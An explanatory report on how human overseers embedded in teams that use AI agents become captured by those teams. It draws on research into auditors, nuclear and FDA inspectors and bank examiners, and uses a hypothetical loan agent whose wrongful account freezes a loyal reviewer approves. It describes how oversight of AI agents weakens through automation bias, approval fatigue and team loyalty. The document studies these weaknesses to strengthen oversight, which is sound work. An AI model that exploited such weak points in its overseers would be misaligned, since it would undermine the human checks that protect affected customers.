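# Human overseers embedded in teams that work with AI agents, and how those teams capture them

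## What an embedded overseer does and what capture means

Companies that give work to AI agents often have a person who reads what an agent proposes and can approve, correct or stop it. An embedded overseer does this from inside the team that uses the agents, attending its meetings and working to its deadlines. This position carries a risk of capture, which is a lasting shift in the overseer's judgement or conduct towards the team's interests and away from the people the oversight is meant to protect.

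*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that services loans and proposes actions on customers' accounts. One employee reviews three hundred of its proposals a day, which leaves 96 seconds for each if the employee does nothing else for eight hours. The agent wrongly proposes freezing some accounts because it relied on something it had inferred about the customers at an earlier step, and the employee approves the freezes. The paper uses the example to show that the lender is still legally responsible for the frozen accounts and that the reviewer's approvals count as evidence of a failed oversight design.

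In an embedded version of the example, the reviewer sits with the loan-servicing team. Colleagues cannot close a case until the reviewer approves it, and everyone can see whose queue it is in. The agent is right nearly all the time. When a doubtful freeze comes up at four in the afternoon, the reviewer can see that questioning it will make a colleague stay late, while approving it may harm a borrower whom nobody in the room has met. One such afternoon proves nothing, but after a year of them the reviewer may no longer find such a freeze doubtful.

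An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions with tools towards a goal, with little step-by-step instruction. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop in which the system plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. An overseer is a person whose job is to review, approve, correct or stop what an agent does. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) does not count monitoring performance or making engineering decisions as oversight, even if these tasks fill most of an overseer's day.

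The host team is the team or company in which the overseer works. An overseer is independent if they can reach and act on a finding the host team dislikes, without the team being able to prevent or punish it. This is a stricter test than the usual organisational one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), for instance, requires the reviewer to be distinct from the team that builds or operates the models, as shown by reporting lines and a register of conflicts of interest. These safeguards are useful, but a reviewer can formally report to another department and still depend on the team for every explanation of what the agent did.

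### Four positions

When a coding agent asks for permission to delete a folder and its user clicks yes, the user is briefly the overseer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how much this role demands. The user has to pursue their own goal, grant permissions, judge whether each step is accurate and try to foresee its consequences. After enough prompts, people stop attending to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. "Capture" is an odd word for this case, because from the start the same person wants to finish the task and has a duty to check it. Sterz and colleagues call this a role conflict. In their hiring example, a manager must invite only the best candidates and also guard against unfair rankings, but the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look weaker.

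A reviewer inside a team, like the employee on the loan desk, checks agents that colleagues run. The reviewer's duty is separate from the team's work, but the reviewer has the same deadline as the team and often the same manager.

A company's own safety or compliance staff are further removed from the loan team and may not report through it at all. But their host is the company, so even if they are independent of the loan team, they can still lean towards a launch date that the whole company wants.

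An outside evaluator who works on site is paid by someone other than the company. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to this arrangement in September 2026. The company still decides which systems the evaluator sees and whether the evaluator can stay.

The team reviewer, the safety officer and the on-site evaluator are all embedded overseers in the full sense. Each has a host that can win them over, but the hosts differ in who they are and what they can give or withhold.

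### Why put the overseer inside at all

An overseer outside a team sees less than one embedded in it, as the American nuclear regulator, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), learned from its own inspectors. They used to travel to reactors from five regional offices, and according to *Is It Working*, a summary of a review by Congress's audit office, they spent about 25 percent of their time on site and the rest preparing and evaluating. In June 1974 the agency began a two-year trial that posted two inspectors near the reactors, covering four sites between them. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*, the agency adopted resident inspectors in 1977, expanded the program faster after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, and had them at every operating nuclear plant site in the country by 1981.

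The case for having an overseer present is at least as strong with AI agents. Finished outputs show only part of what went wrong. Mitchell and colleagues say an overseer would also have to follow the agent's written reasoning, its choice of tools, its changes of plan, and its exchanges with other components. Much of this appears quickly, and some of it disappears. In the lending example, the error arose while the agent was planning, but the reviewer saw it only at the approval stage. Someone who knew the team's system from the inside would be more likely to ask where the agent got its idea about the customer.

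The nuclear regulator also recognized that embedding inspectors can weaken their objectivity. Resident inspectors live in the communities around their plants, and the NRC discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees and moves them on after seven years at most (NRC, 2022). In the 1990s the Commission asked its staff to set out the balance between objectivity and continuity of expertise (NRC, 1997). The two conflict because inspectors get to know the people at a plant during the same years that they learn how it works.

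The trade-off is harder in banking. Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump* describes a confidential study that the New York Fed commissioned in 2009. The study found that examiners posted inside banks depended on good relations with the bankers to get their work done, and often thought that avoiding confrontation would help. These examiners therefore needed the bankers' goodwill as well as a desk in the building, and the bankers could cooperate less with an examiner who made trouble. The Conversation's *Banking tail often wags the Fed's regulatory dog* concludes that some capture is unavoidable because continuous supervision requires closeness. That may be right, but the nuclear regulator's rules on friendships and length of stay only make sense if the amount of capture can vary.

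### Capture without a bribe

The term "capture" comes from the study of regulators. *Ideas Learning and Reputation* (2022) traces regulatory capture to law and economics, including the economist George Stigler's 1971 work, and places it within the view that regulation follows the influence of the firms it governs. People also use the term loosely after disasters. In the introduction to their edited volume, *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss remark that observers seemed to find capture everywhere after the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and a run of oil spills and mine explosions. Their volume counts regulation as captured only when the industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns it away from the public interest and towards the industry's own.

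In the traditional account of capture, regulators act out of material self-interest. An official may take a bribe or hope for a better-paid job in the industry, or an agency may depend on the firms it regulates for its funding. Even this account is not mainly about corruption. Zingales (2014) writes in *Preventing Economists’ Capture* that economists who speak of capture don't mean that regulators lack integrity, and that capture would be simpler to fight if it came only from illegal behaviour.

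Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, a chapter in the same volume, goes further and describes capture without a material motive. He calls it cultural capture because it works through shared understandings that nobody states. Regulators are more likely to adopt a position when it comes from people they regard as their own group (identification), from people of higher status, or from people in their social circle. His best illustration is from 2010, when staff setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person said. The speaker worked for the bank's regulator, which Kwak says typically keeps a group of employees on site at large institutions.

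The obvious objection to cultural capture is that nobody can prove it. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, says the hard part was telling it apart from plain ideology, and Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, fully concedes the problem, since regulatory decisions always have too many causes. His chapter opens with the example of Barbara Smiley, a Californian who sued Citibank over credit-card late fees in 1992. During the litigation, the bank's main federal regulator proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which put Citibank under the law of South Dakota alone, and the bank won in the Supreme Court. This looks like capture, but someone can argue in good faith that sparing banks fifty sets of fee rules makes credit cheaper.

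The looser notion of capture fits overseers of AI agents. Here, capture means a lasting shift in the overseer towards the host team's interests, whether or not anyone intended it. The loan desk can capture its reviewer without anyone setting out to win the reviewer over. A reviewer who approves one case too easily on a bad day isn't captured, because the shift has to last.

### Four routes to the same approval

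Suppose an auditor finds the frozen accounts a year later and opens the reviewer's log. Every line is marked "approved", which could have several explanations.

The reviewer may have had automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Sterz and colleagues point out that this is most likely with a system that performs well, because it is then rational to turn one's attention elsewhere, and that a long run without bad consequences leads to "learned carelessness". This can happen even to a reviewer who works alone. The reviewer may instead have lacked skill, and read the proposal with care but been unable to tell that the inference was improper. Or somebody may have paid for the approval, in which case the reviewer recognised the fault and approved the proposal anyway. A captured reviewer has the skill and has taken no money, but now weighs the fault differently.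 The freeze looks like ordinary caution, or it looks wrong but not wrong enough to hold up people who are usually right.

A long run of unchanged approvals may reflect a strong model or a ceremonial review, and Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn against confusing the two in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known, non-zero error rate is not reviewing. The absence of overrides then shows that something is wrong with the oversight, but not what.

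The difference matters because the remedies differ. Training helps an unskilled reviewer but does little for a captured one. Moving the reviewer to a different team that has the same agent and review load should weaken capture, at least for a while, but not automation bias. In real teams, these causes will overlap. For example, a reviewer whose skill has faded has to ask colleagues what the agent was doing, and those colleagues want the work approved.

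### From fault to stop

An overseer who stops a fault has done three things: seen it, judged it to be a fault, and acted. Multiplying the chances gives the chance that the check works:

P(fault stopped) = P(seen) × P(judged a fault) × P(acted on)

Each term is conditional on the one before, so P(judged a fault) covers only the faults the overseer has seen. This closely resembles DeAngelo's 1981 definition of audit quality, cited by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng in *Measuring Audit Quality*, as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. This report splits "discovers" into seeing and judging because being present in the team helps the overseer see faults, while capture makes the overseer worse at judging them.

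For the last step, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates an overseer's authority to intervene from skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation. An overseer can fail to act because there is no stop button, or despite having one that works. Reid and colleagues say reviewers should be able to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke the agent's access to tools or roll back its actions.

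The figures below are invented, and serve only to show how the steps combine.

| Overseer | Seen | Judged a fault | Acted on | Fault stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional outside reviewer | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| Independent embedded reviewer | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Captured embedded reviewer | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.29 |

Embedding a reviewer doubles the share of faults they see and, if they stay independent, the share they stop. The company would do better with a visiting reviewer only if capture reduced the product of the rates at the other two steps from 0.81 to below half of that, 0.405. A rate of 0.63 at each step is low enough. More access doesn't repair the damage, since a captured reviewer who saw every fault would stop only 36 percent of them. With milder capture, at a rate of 0.7 for both steps, the embedded reviewer would stop 39 percent of faults, still more than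 the visitor. Whether embedding is worth it depends on the actual rates, which would have to be measured.

The model doesn't count false alarms, so an overseer who stopped everything would get a perfect score and be useless. It also gives the overseer no credit for faults the team avoids because someone is watching. Finally, it treats capture as having no effect on whether the overseer notices faults, which is optimistic because an overseer can also learn not to look in certain places.

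Almost nobody has measured these steps for embedded overseers of AI agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on AI oversight is either conceptual or consists of controlled studies with mostly artificial checking tasks, which leave out the pressure from colleagues waiting for an answer. Experiments on "human-AI teams" are less relevant than they sound. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 such papers into five kinds of team, which differ so much that they doubt whether findings about one kind apply to another. Because there are few direct studies of capture around AI agents, much of the evidence has to come from nuclear inspection, bank examination and auditing, which have used embedded overseers for decades. Those overseers check people and firms more than the output of machines, so each finding needs its own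 argument before anyone applies it to a reviewer on a loan desk.

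## How team loyalty changes a reviewer's judgement

A reviewer on a loan desk becomes loyal to the team by working with it, and that loyalty can lead to a bad approval in two ways. The reviewer may come to interpret doubtful cases as the team does, or may still see the problem but find it too hard to raise. Most of the evidence on both comes from auditors. An outside auditor checks a company's accounts on behalf of investors, but works alongside the company's finance staff, who explain the figures and want them approved.

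### From shared work to "we"

Social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s, holds that people draw part of their identity from the groups they belong to. They want to think well of themselves, so they want to think well of the group, and they favour its members over outsiders. Even a trivial grouping can produce this favouritism. In Tajfel's early experiments, schoolboys were put into one of two groups, supposedly based on how they had estimated the number of dots on a screen. They then gave more money to members of their own group than to the other boys, although they didn't know who was in their group and kept none of the money themselves.

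A job gives people much more in common than dots do. The reviewer on the loan desk picks up the team's shorthand, eats lunch with the team and is thanked when the queue clears. At some point the reviewer stops saying "they sent three hundred cases today" and starts saying "we got through three hundred cases today". This change of pronoun is a fair sign of identification, the degree to which a person counts membership of a group as part of who they are.

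In 2000 the Independence Standards Board listed familiarity with the client as one of five threats to an auditor's independence. Bamber and Iyer (2007) gauged this threat in *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity* by measuring how strongly 252 practising auditors identified with a client. They found that auditors do identify with their clients, and that those who identified more strongly were more likely to go along with the client's preferred position.

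In a survey of 141 auditors in Sweden, all outside the four largest firms, Svanberg and Öhman (2015) found the same link and also tied identification to a wider set of acts that lower audit quality (*Auditors' identification with their clients*). In another Swedish survey, *Client-identified auditor's initial negotiation tactics*, 152 experienced audit partners imagined negotiating with their largest client. The more they identified with the client, the more likely they were to open by conceding or compromising.

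Surveys like these can't show what causes what, because an auditor who gives way for some other reason may feel closer to the client afterwards. Bauer (2015), in *The Effects of Client Identity Strength and Professional Identity Salience*, addressed this with two experiments in which the auditors had no history with the client. Auditors who identified more strongly with the client, because they shared its values, agreed more with its preferred accounting, unless something had brought their professional identity to mind. This identification can form quickly, which is one reason to doubt that limits on length of service are enough.

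A persuasive manager can also sway a reviewer who doesn't feel part of the team. Neidermeyer and co-authors (2017) surveyed 198 practising auditors in Sweden about transformational leadership, in which a manager inspires people with a vision rather than bargaining with them. Auditors were less objective when the client's leaders had this style, and how much they identified with the client explained only part of the effect.

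### How a loyal reviewer reads doubtful evidence

Loyalty can sway a reviewer most when the evidence is ambiguous. In an earlier thesis, *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience*, Bauer gave experienced auditors one ambiguous task and one unambiguous one. Auditors who identified more strongly with the client sided with it more on the ambiguous task, but the results on the unambiguous task were inconclusive. This fits the expectation that clear facts protect a reviewer's judgement, but doesn't prove it. For example, freezing the wrong customer's account is wrong however much the reviewer likes the team. But a freeze based on an inference about the customer's finances could be prudent or improper, so a loyal reviewer can approve it without feeling conflicted.

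The best numbers come from Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*. They gave 139 auditors from a Big Four firm, nine of whom later withdrew their answers, five short accounting cases chosen because the rules gave no clear answer. Half read that they worked for the company whose accounts they were judging, and the others read that they worked for an outside investor thinking of putting money into it. Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29 percent of the time, against 21 percent for those working for the investor.

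This happened although the auditors had never met anyone from the company and didn't have to justify their answers to anyone. They also had good reason to be on guard, since the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had closed after its conviction for obstructing justice. The evidence from the experiment's second measure, how favourably the auditors valued the disputed items, is weaker. The valuations leaned towards the company, but Moore and colleagues report the result as not significant, with a p-value of 0.081, although the test statistic printed beside it would normally give a value just under 0.05.

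The main result gives a rough size for the bias in the model of seeing, judging and acting. Objections fell from 79 percent of cases to 71 percent, or by about a tenth. With the invented figures for the loan desk, an embedded reviewer with a bias of this size would still do much better than an occasional visitor. But the cases had no agreed right answer, so not every lost objection was a missed fault. The treatment was also only a line of text about who had hired the auditor, which is very different from working beside a team for a year.

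An auditor seldom works out the accounts from scratch. The client proposes an accounting treatment and the auditor accepts or rejects it, just as a person reviewing an AI agent's work accepts or rejects its proposals. The researchers suspected that people are less objective when they only have to assent, so in the experiment they had some of the auditors work out their own answer before judging the client's. This made no detectable difference. Having reviewers commit to a view before they see the agent's may still help against automation bias, but the experiment found no evidence that it helps against loyalty.

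During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American military placed reporters inside combat units, where they travelled and slept with the soldiers they wrote about. *Embedding Journalists in Military Combat Units* (Pfau and colleagues, 2004) compared newspaper stories by embedded reporters with stories by others. The embedded reporters' stories were more favourable to the military in their overall tone and in how they portrayed individual troops. Perhaps the reporters had come to identify with the soldiers. But an embedded reporter also sees different things, such as a soldier sharing his water, and doesn't see the street after the unit has left it. A favourable story may therefore be a fair account of the limited events the reporter saw. Similarly, a reviewer who sees the loan team all day and never sees the borrowers may favour the team out of loyalty or because of this limited view.

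### Bias without a decision to be biased

In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) propose that auditors are compromised through "moral seduction". Pressures to slant a conclusion build up gradually, and most professionals don't notice. They feel that each decision was justified, and they regard worries about conflicts of interest as exaggerations by people who don't understand the work. Moore and colleagues think the popular picture of an auditor who knows the accounts are wrong and signs anyway is too harsh on most auditors and too hopeful about the remedy.

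The argument relies on motivated reasoning, the habit of testing welcome conclusions less severely than unwelcome ones. An auditor whose income and daily relations depend on the client has a reason to welcome clean accounts. The auditor still looks at the evidence and reaches a conclusion it can support, and so sees nothing wrong when reflecting on the decision. An auditor's sincere claim to be independent is therefore poor evidence of independence. Moore and colleagues treat this as the practical point, and it applies equally to a reviewer who honestly says that friendship with the team has never affected a decision.

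The 2010 paper suggests how this happens. When people notice that they have acted against a belief, it is often easiest to change the belief, since the act is already done. They also recall arguments they have made for one side more readily than arguments for the other. Suppose the loan reviewer explains to an angry customer on Tuesday why the freeze was reasonable. When a similar case comes up on Wednesday, the reviewer easily recalls that explanation.

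Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman tested whether people believe their own slanted judgements. They put 112 members of the public in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, to negotiate the sale of a company. Each agent publicly estimated the company's value, then gave a private estimate that only the experimenter saw. Agents earned an extra three dollars if their private estimate came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure, so those who knew they had slanted the public estimate had a reason to correct it. The private estimates were biased too, and the researchers concluded that the agents believed them.

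*Ethical Dilemmas in Auditing* applies the theory to auditing through a hypothetical case put to eighty experienced auditors. They were reluctant to issue a warning about a failing client because they feared that the warning itself would make the client collapse. The paper classes this reluctance as unintentional, which seems doubtful, since someone who holds back a warning for fear of its consequences may be doing so deliberately.

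Nelson criticised moral seduction theory in the journal that published it, arguing for trusting the auditing profession and collecting more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was riskier than reform. The evidence partly supports each side. The experiments make a good case that people can be biased without knowing it. They provide much less evidence of the gradual accumulation that gives the theory its name, because they put people in a role once and measured them soon afterwards. A build-up over months is a reasonable inference, but it needs evidence from people who stayed in the job.

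### Seeing the fault and saying nothing

A reviewer can also approve a freeze while privately thinking it wrong. Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s are the standard demonstration. Asch showed groups a line and asked which of three others matched it in length. People working alone almost never got this wrong. But all except one member of each group were working for Asch, and on certain rounds they all gave the same wrong answer aloud. The real participants went along with the group about 37 percent of the time on those rounds, though roughly a quarter of them never did.

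In one variation of the experiment, one other person in the room gave the right answer, and conformity fell by about three quarters. In another, participants wrote their answers down privately, and conformity also dropped sharply, which suggests that much of it was public compliance by people who could see the lines clearly. But even with a task this simple, many of those who had yielded said in interviews afterwards that they had come to think the majority must be right and their own eyes wrong.

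The difference matters for oversight because a reviewer who stays silent still has the information, and might share it if someone outside the team asked privately or if one colleague agreed. Reviewers who have come to see the freeze as ordinary caution no longer think there is anything to report.

An auditor who challenges a client risks more than the brief embarrassment Asch's participants faced, because the client may stop cooperating. *Auditor Skepticism and Client Ill Will* reports two experiments on how clients respond to a highly sceptical auditor. The clients reacted badly, became more likely to recommend changing auditors and handed over less evidence. Similarly, a reviewer's objection on a loan desk could lead the team to share less information, which would make the next fault harder to see.

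Field evidence is more encouraging. *Auditor-Client Disagreements and Independence* draws on experienced auditors' recollections of actual disputes with clients' managers. In most of the disputes where the auditor conceded nothing, the relationship stayed the same or grew stronger. Pressure from the client damaged the relationship but didn't seem to affect whether the auditor gave way, and auditors were more likely to hold firm when the issue was important. People tend to remember the times they stood firm favorably, and auditors who lost a client over a dispute may not have been available to take part. Still, the finding raises the possibility that reviewers overestimate how much an objection will harm them.

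Pressure can backfire. *Auditor's Dilemma*, from Smith School of Business, summarises experiments in which German and American auditors became less willing to accept a client's aggressive accounting the more pressure they felt from the client. The auditors with the greatest affinity for the client's interests were also the most sensitive to that pressure. If reviewers react the same way, a team lead who pressures one may meet more resistance than a lead who has been consistently friendly.

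### Loyalty to the agent, the colleagues or the project

A company's auditor can be loyal to the company or to its people. A reviewer on a team with AI agents can also be loyal to the agent itself. The difference matters in practice because replacing the agent's software would end the reviewer's loyalty to the agent but not to colleagues.

There is little sign so far that people become loyal to an AI system as they do to a group. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024), 20 teams of three or four people spent 40 minutes solving a puzzle while an AI voice offered scripted hints. Seventy-seven percent of participants did not consider the voice a member of the team, but it still influenced them. Teams talked more about whatever the voice had just mentioned, and they adopted some of its vocabulary even when its hints were useless.

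In a separate experiment, 97 people answered customer complaints with help from ChatGPT, which Riedl and colleagues had instructed to be either warm or formal. Each participant then had a five-minute interview with a person. Participants' remarks shared an average of 3.00 words with what the chatbot had written for them, compared with 2.79 with what it had written for people in the other group. The effect was small, but it persisted after participants stopped using the chatbot. An overseer could pick up an agent's way of describing a case, and with it the agent's framing of what the case is about, without feeling attached to the agent.

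In the puzzle experiment, teams whose unhelpful assistant sounded like a robot showed the most cohesion, which the researchers measured partly by how often members said words such as "we". Teams whose equally unhelpful assistant sounded human showed poor cohesion. The suggested explanation, from social identity theory, is that people united against an obvious outsider, and that a human voice made the assistant harder to exclude. With five teams in each condition, the result is tentative, but it suggests that loyalty to colleagues need not favour the agent. A reviewer who is loyal to a team that dislikes its agent will probably check that agent rigorously.

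A team's trust in its agent seems to influence a reviewer's own. Erengin, Briker and de Jong (2024), in *You, Me, and the AI*, ran an online experiment with people who had work experience, and then observed trust in a physically embodied AI with money at stake. In both studies, a human teammate's trust in the AI strongly predicted the participant's. The link disappeared when the participant thought the teammate was untrustworthy. This is a concern for embedded reviewers because they usually have good reason to trust their colleagues, who wouldn't be using the agent if they thought it was bad.

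When a team of humans and AI makes a mistake, people tend to hold the humans responsible. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) described a bank's two-member lending team to about 1,800 people across four studies. The team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and nothing in the story showed which member was at fault. People assigned a human member 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI system than when both were human. They did so even when they imagined themselves as that member. The researchers attribute this to a belief that the AI has less freedom to act otherwise, and they found no support for the idea that people felt threatened by it.

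The studies weren't preregistered, and they measured opinions about an imagined error, so we can only guess how they apply to actual reviewing. A reviewer who expects to be blamed has a reason to check carefully before a freeze, but also a reason to keep quiet if a bad one goes through.

Research on loyalty to the project, meaning the launch or product the team has worked on for months, is the hardest to find. The closest example is the 2010 experiment, in which buyers' and sellers' agents took on their side's goal in a single session, but it involved no AI system. Researchers have tested auditors' loyalty to the client and, in teams that work with AI, trust in the system and how colleagues shape that trust. None of the experiments here gave anyone a duty to check an AI agent on behalf of people outside the team.

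That gap is partly due to how the field defines human-AI teams. The definitions that Hughes and Habli collect require a team's members to work towards a common goal, but an overseer's duty sometimes conflicts with that goal. Their classification also separates teams formed for a single occasion, such as a 40-minute puzzle, from lasting teams, where an embedded reviewer's loyalties form.

### What can offset loyalty to the team

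Auditors can identify with their profession as well as with a client. Bamber and Iyer found that auditors who identified more with the profession, and those with more experience, were less likely to go along with the client. Bauer found that reminding auditors of their professional identity removed the effect of client identification and made them more sceptical. In his thesis, however, auditors with a stronger professional identity did not agree less with the client, even after he had reminded them of it. The effect seems to depend on whether auditors are thinking about their profession when they make the decision, which a reminder can achieve more easily than reassigning people.

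Professional values also vary within a profession. *The Client as a Source of Institutional Conformity* compared auditors who mainly serve listed companies with auditors who mainly serve companies with a single owner. The two groups differed in which professional values they held important and in how closely members agreed on them. If clients can shape what auditors think good auditing is, then reminding auditors of their professional values may call up values that clients have already influenced. An overseer of AI agents usually has no licence to lose and no professional body to consult, so a company that wants the reviewer to think of borrowers when making a decision will have to provide the reminder itself.

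Herda and Lavelle (2015), in *Client identification and client commitment in a privately held client setting*, report that identifying with a client and being committed to it have opposite effects on an auditor's objectivity. So signs of a good working relationship between an overseer and the host team don't always indicate capture.

Trust within a team can also make it easier to object. Amy Edmondson's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999) studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety, the shared belief that a team is a safe place to take interpersonal risks, were more willing to ask for help and discuss their mistakes. This suggests that a reviewer whom the team likes and trusts should find it easier to question a freeze than a stranger would.

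A person whose job is to object may reduce a team's psychological safety. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, put 905 people into three-member online groups for ten-minute discussions. Some groups secretly included AI members, which the researchers had programmed to be either encouraging or contrarian. The contrarian ones, which challenged and questioned what others wrote, lowered psychological safety and the quality of the discussion. The encouraging ones improved the discussion and left safety unchanged. These were strangers in a brief chat, and a reviewer with an earned reputation could surely disagree with less harm. Even so, a team mostly sees an overseer question and disagree.

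Speaking up in a team also differs from reporting on it. Edmondson's teams discussed their mistakes among themselves to improve their work, but an overseer sometimes has to take a finding to someone the team would prefer not to involve. A reviewer may feel free to tell the team lead that a freeze looks wrong, yet accept the lead's explanation and never mention the concern to the compliance department.

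## What long contact does to inspectors, examiners and auditors

The experiments on auditors' loyalty were too brief to show what long contact does. Inspection records are better evidence, because the same inspector often returns to the same restaurant, factory or plant, and researchers can compare that inspector's findings with a newcomer's.

### Inspectors who keep coming back

Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, studied restaurant inspections in Florida. After adjusting for how strict each inspector usually was, they found that a new inspector reported 13 to 18 percent more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit. Restaurants that had improved between visits would have given the new inspector less to report, so improvement can't explain the gap. Jin and Lee think inspectors probably pay more attention on a first visit. But the records would show the same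 pattern if the previous inspector had grown friendly with the owner, or if the new one wrote up trivial faults to be on the safe side.

Researchers found a much smaller effect in factories. Multinational companies hire "social auditors" to check suppliers' standards on matters such as wages, child labour and fire safety. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. When the team included someone who had audited the factory before, it reported 4 percent fewer violations, or about 6.2 compared with an average of 6.5. The analysis compares each factory with itself at other times and allows for how many audits it had already had. The auditing firm said it assigned people by language, availability and the need for a qualified team leader, which makes it less likely that returning auditors were simply going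 to the factories that had improved most.

Short and colleagues suggest two reasons for the drop. Returning auditors may concentrate on the areas where they found problems last time and miss new ones, or they may come to share the managers' view of what counts as a problem. A count of violations doesn't show whether auditors missed a problem or saw it and decided it wasn't one.

A more basic weakness of counts is that nobody knows how many violations there were to find. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) got around this in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* by asking whether inspections predicted later trouble. They studied American medical device plants, which investigators from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspect. Their data covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 product recalls at 2,244 plants over seven years, according to DOTmed (2017).

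Plants that did well in inspections generally had fewer recalls afterwards, as they should if inspections are informative, but the link became unreliable as the same investigator kept returning. Recalls also became more likely, whatever the inspection had concluded. Compared with an investigator's first visit to a plant, the risk of a recall was 21 percent higher at the second visit and 57 percent higher at the third.

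One rival explanation is that the FDA sends investigators back to plants that are already in trouble. But in the study's online appendices, neither recent recalls nor the result of the previous inspection predicted how often the same investigator returned to a plant. The same investigator did return more often to plants whose devices needed the strictest form of approval, but the main analysis accounts for that. Siemsen's explanation, in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study*, is that managers become familiar with an investigator and the plant relaxes its standards. If he is right, long contact increases the number of faults as well as letting more of them through, and the formula for stopping faults leaves out that increase.

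The appendices also separate repeat visits by whether a different investigator had inspected the plant in between. In 73 percent of repeat visits, none had, and each further consecutive visit by the same investigator was associated with a recall risk roughly a fifth higher. When a different investigator had inspected the plant in between, the risk was about 40 percent lower. Knowing the plant therefore doesn't seem harmful in itself.

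That result rests on only 423 inspections, and the FDA didn't assign investigators at random. DOTmed reports that the researchers project rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, but they calculated that figure from these correlations and didn't test it in a trial.

### A softer inspector or a safer site

When an overseer reports fewer faults than a year ago, there are two possible reasons, and a simple identity shows both:

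faults reported = faults present × share of them the overseer finds and reports

On average, a factory's fourth audit recorded 2.8 fewer violations than its first, but having a returning auditor on the team accounted for a drop of only 0.3. Most of the decline probably came from factories fixing what earlier audits had exposed, rather than from auditors becoming more lenient.

Changing the inspector helps explain a fall in findings because it can alter the share of faults found while leaving the site unchanged. Suppose the reviewer on the loan desk questioned 60 of every 1,000 proposals in the first month and 30 of every 1,000 a year later. A successor then reviews the same agent's proposals on the same kind of cases and questions 50 of every 1,000. If the two reviewers were equally strict when they were new, the agent's improvement explains about 10 of the drop of 30, and a change in the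 first reviewer explains the other 20. If the successor had also questioned only 30, the agent's improvement would explain the whole drop.

The figures are invented, and the assumption of equal strictness matters a lot. Jin and Lee could estimate each Florida inspector's standards from inspections of other restaurants, but a company with one reviewer on one desk has no such comparison. The newcomer's extra objections may also be false alarms. Short and colleagues cite research in which new government inspectors wrote up every violation because they didn't yet know which ones were dangerous.

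An inspector who has softened won't necessarily report less. At the device plants, repeat visits had no detectable effect on the chance of the most serious result, a finding that called for official action. An agency that tracked only its rate of serious findings would have missed the rise in recall risk. Ball prefers recalls as a measure because they are hard to manipulate. They are imperfect, since manufacturers start most recalls themselves and a more careful company may recall more, but they are a useful check on inspectors because inspectors don't produce them. On a loan desk, the nearest equivalent might be the number of freezes that the lender later has to reverse after a customer complains.

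### Examiners stationed inside the banks

Unlike the inspectors in these studies, who went home between visits, examiners at large banks worked inside the banks. That makes Anthropic's comparison of its planned on-site evaluators with bank examiners uncomfortable. In 2009, after the financial crisis, Bill Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to study the New York Fed's supervision of banks (Beim, 2014, Senate testimony). His report was the study that found examiners relying on bankers' goodwill.

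The report also criticized the New York Fed itself. According to an account of the report in Common Dreams (2014), managers made decisions by consensus and put findings through layers of vetting that weakened them. Examiners were afraid to speak up in case they made a mistake or contradicted a superior. An examiner could therefore correctly identify and record a problem at a bank without the finding having any effect.

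A footnote in Beim's report quotes a supervisor who said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." The remark is usually repeated as proof that examiners inside banks become captured. PropertyCasualty360 (2014) recounts that senior officials asked Beim to remove it and he refused. Three weeks is very little time to form an attachment, though, so if the supervisor was right, newcomers were picking up an attitude that was already there. Replacing one examiner with another would then have changed little, as long as the newcomer joined the same colleagues and reported to the same managers.

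Some of the people Beim interviewed instead attributed the deference to the examiners' lack of "seniority, training, experience and confidence", according to the report as quoted in CU Times (2014). A junior examiner may give way to a senior banker without having any sympathy for the bank. Such an examiner needs more experience, which frequent rotation would make harder to get.

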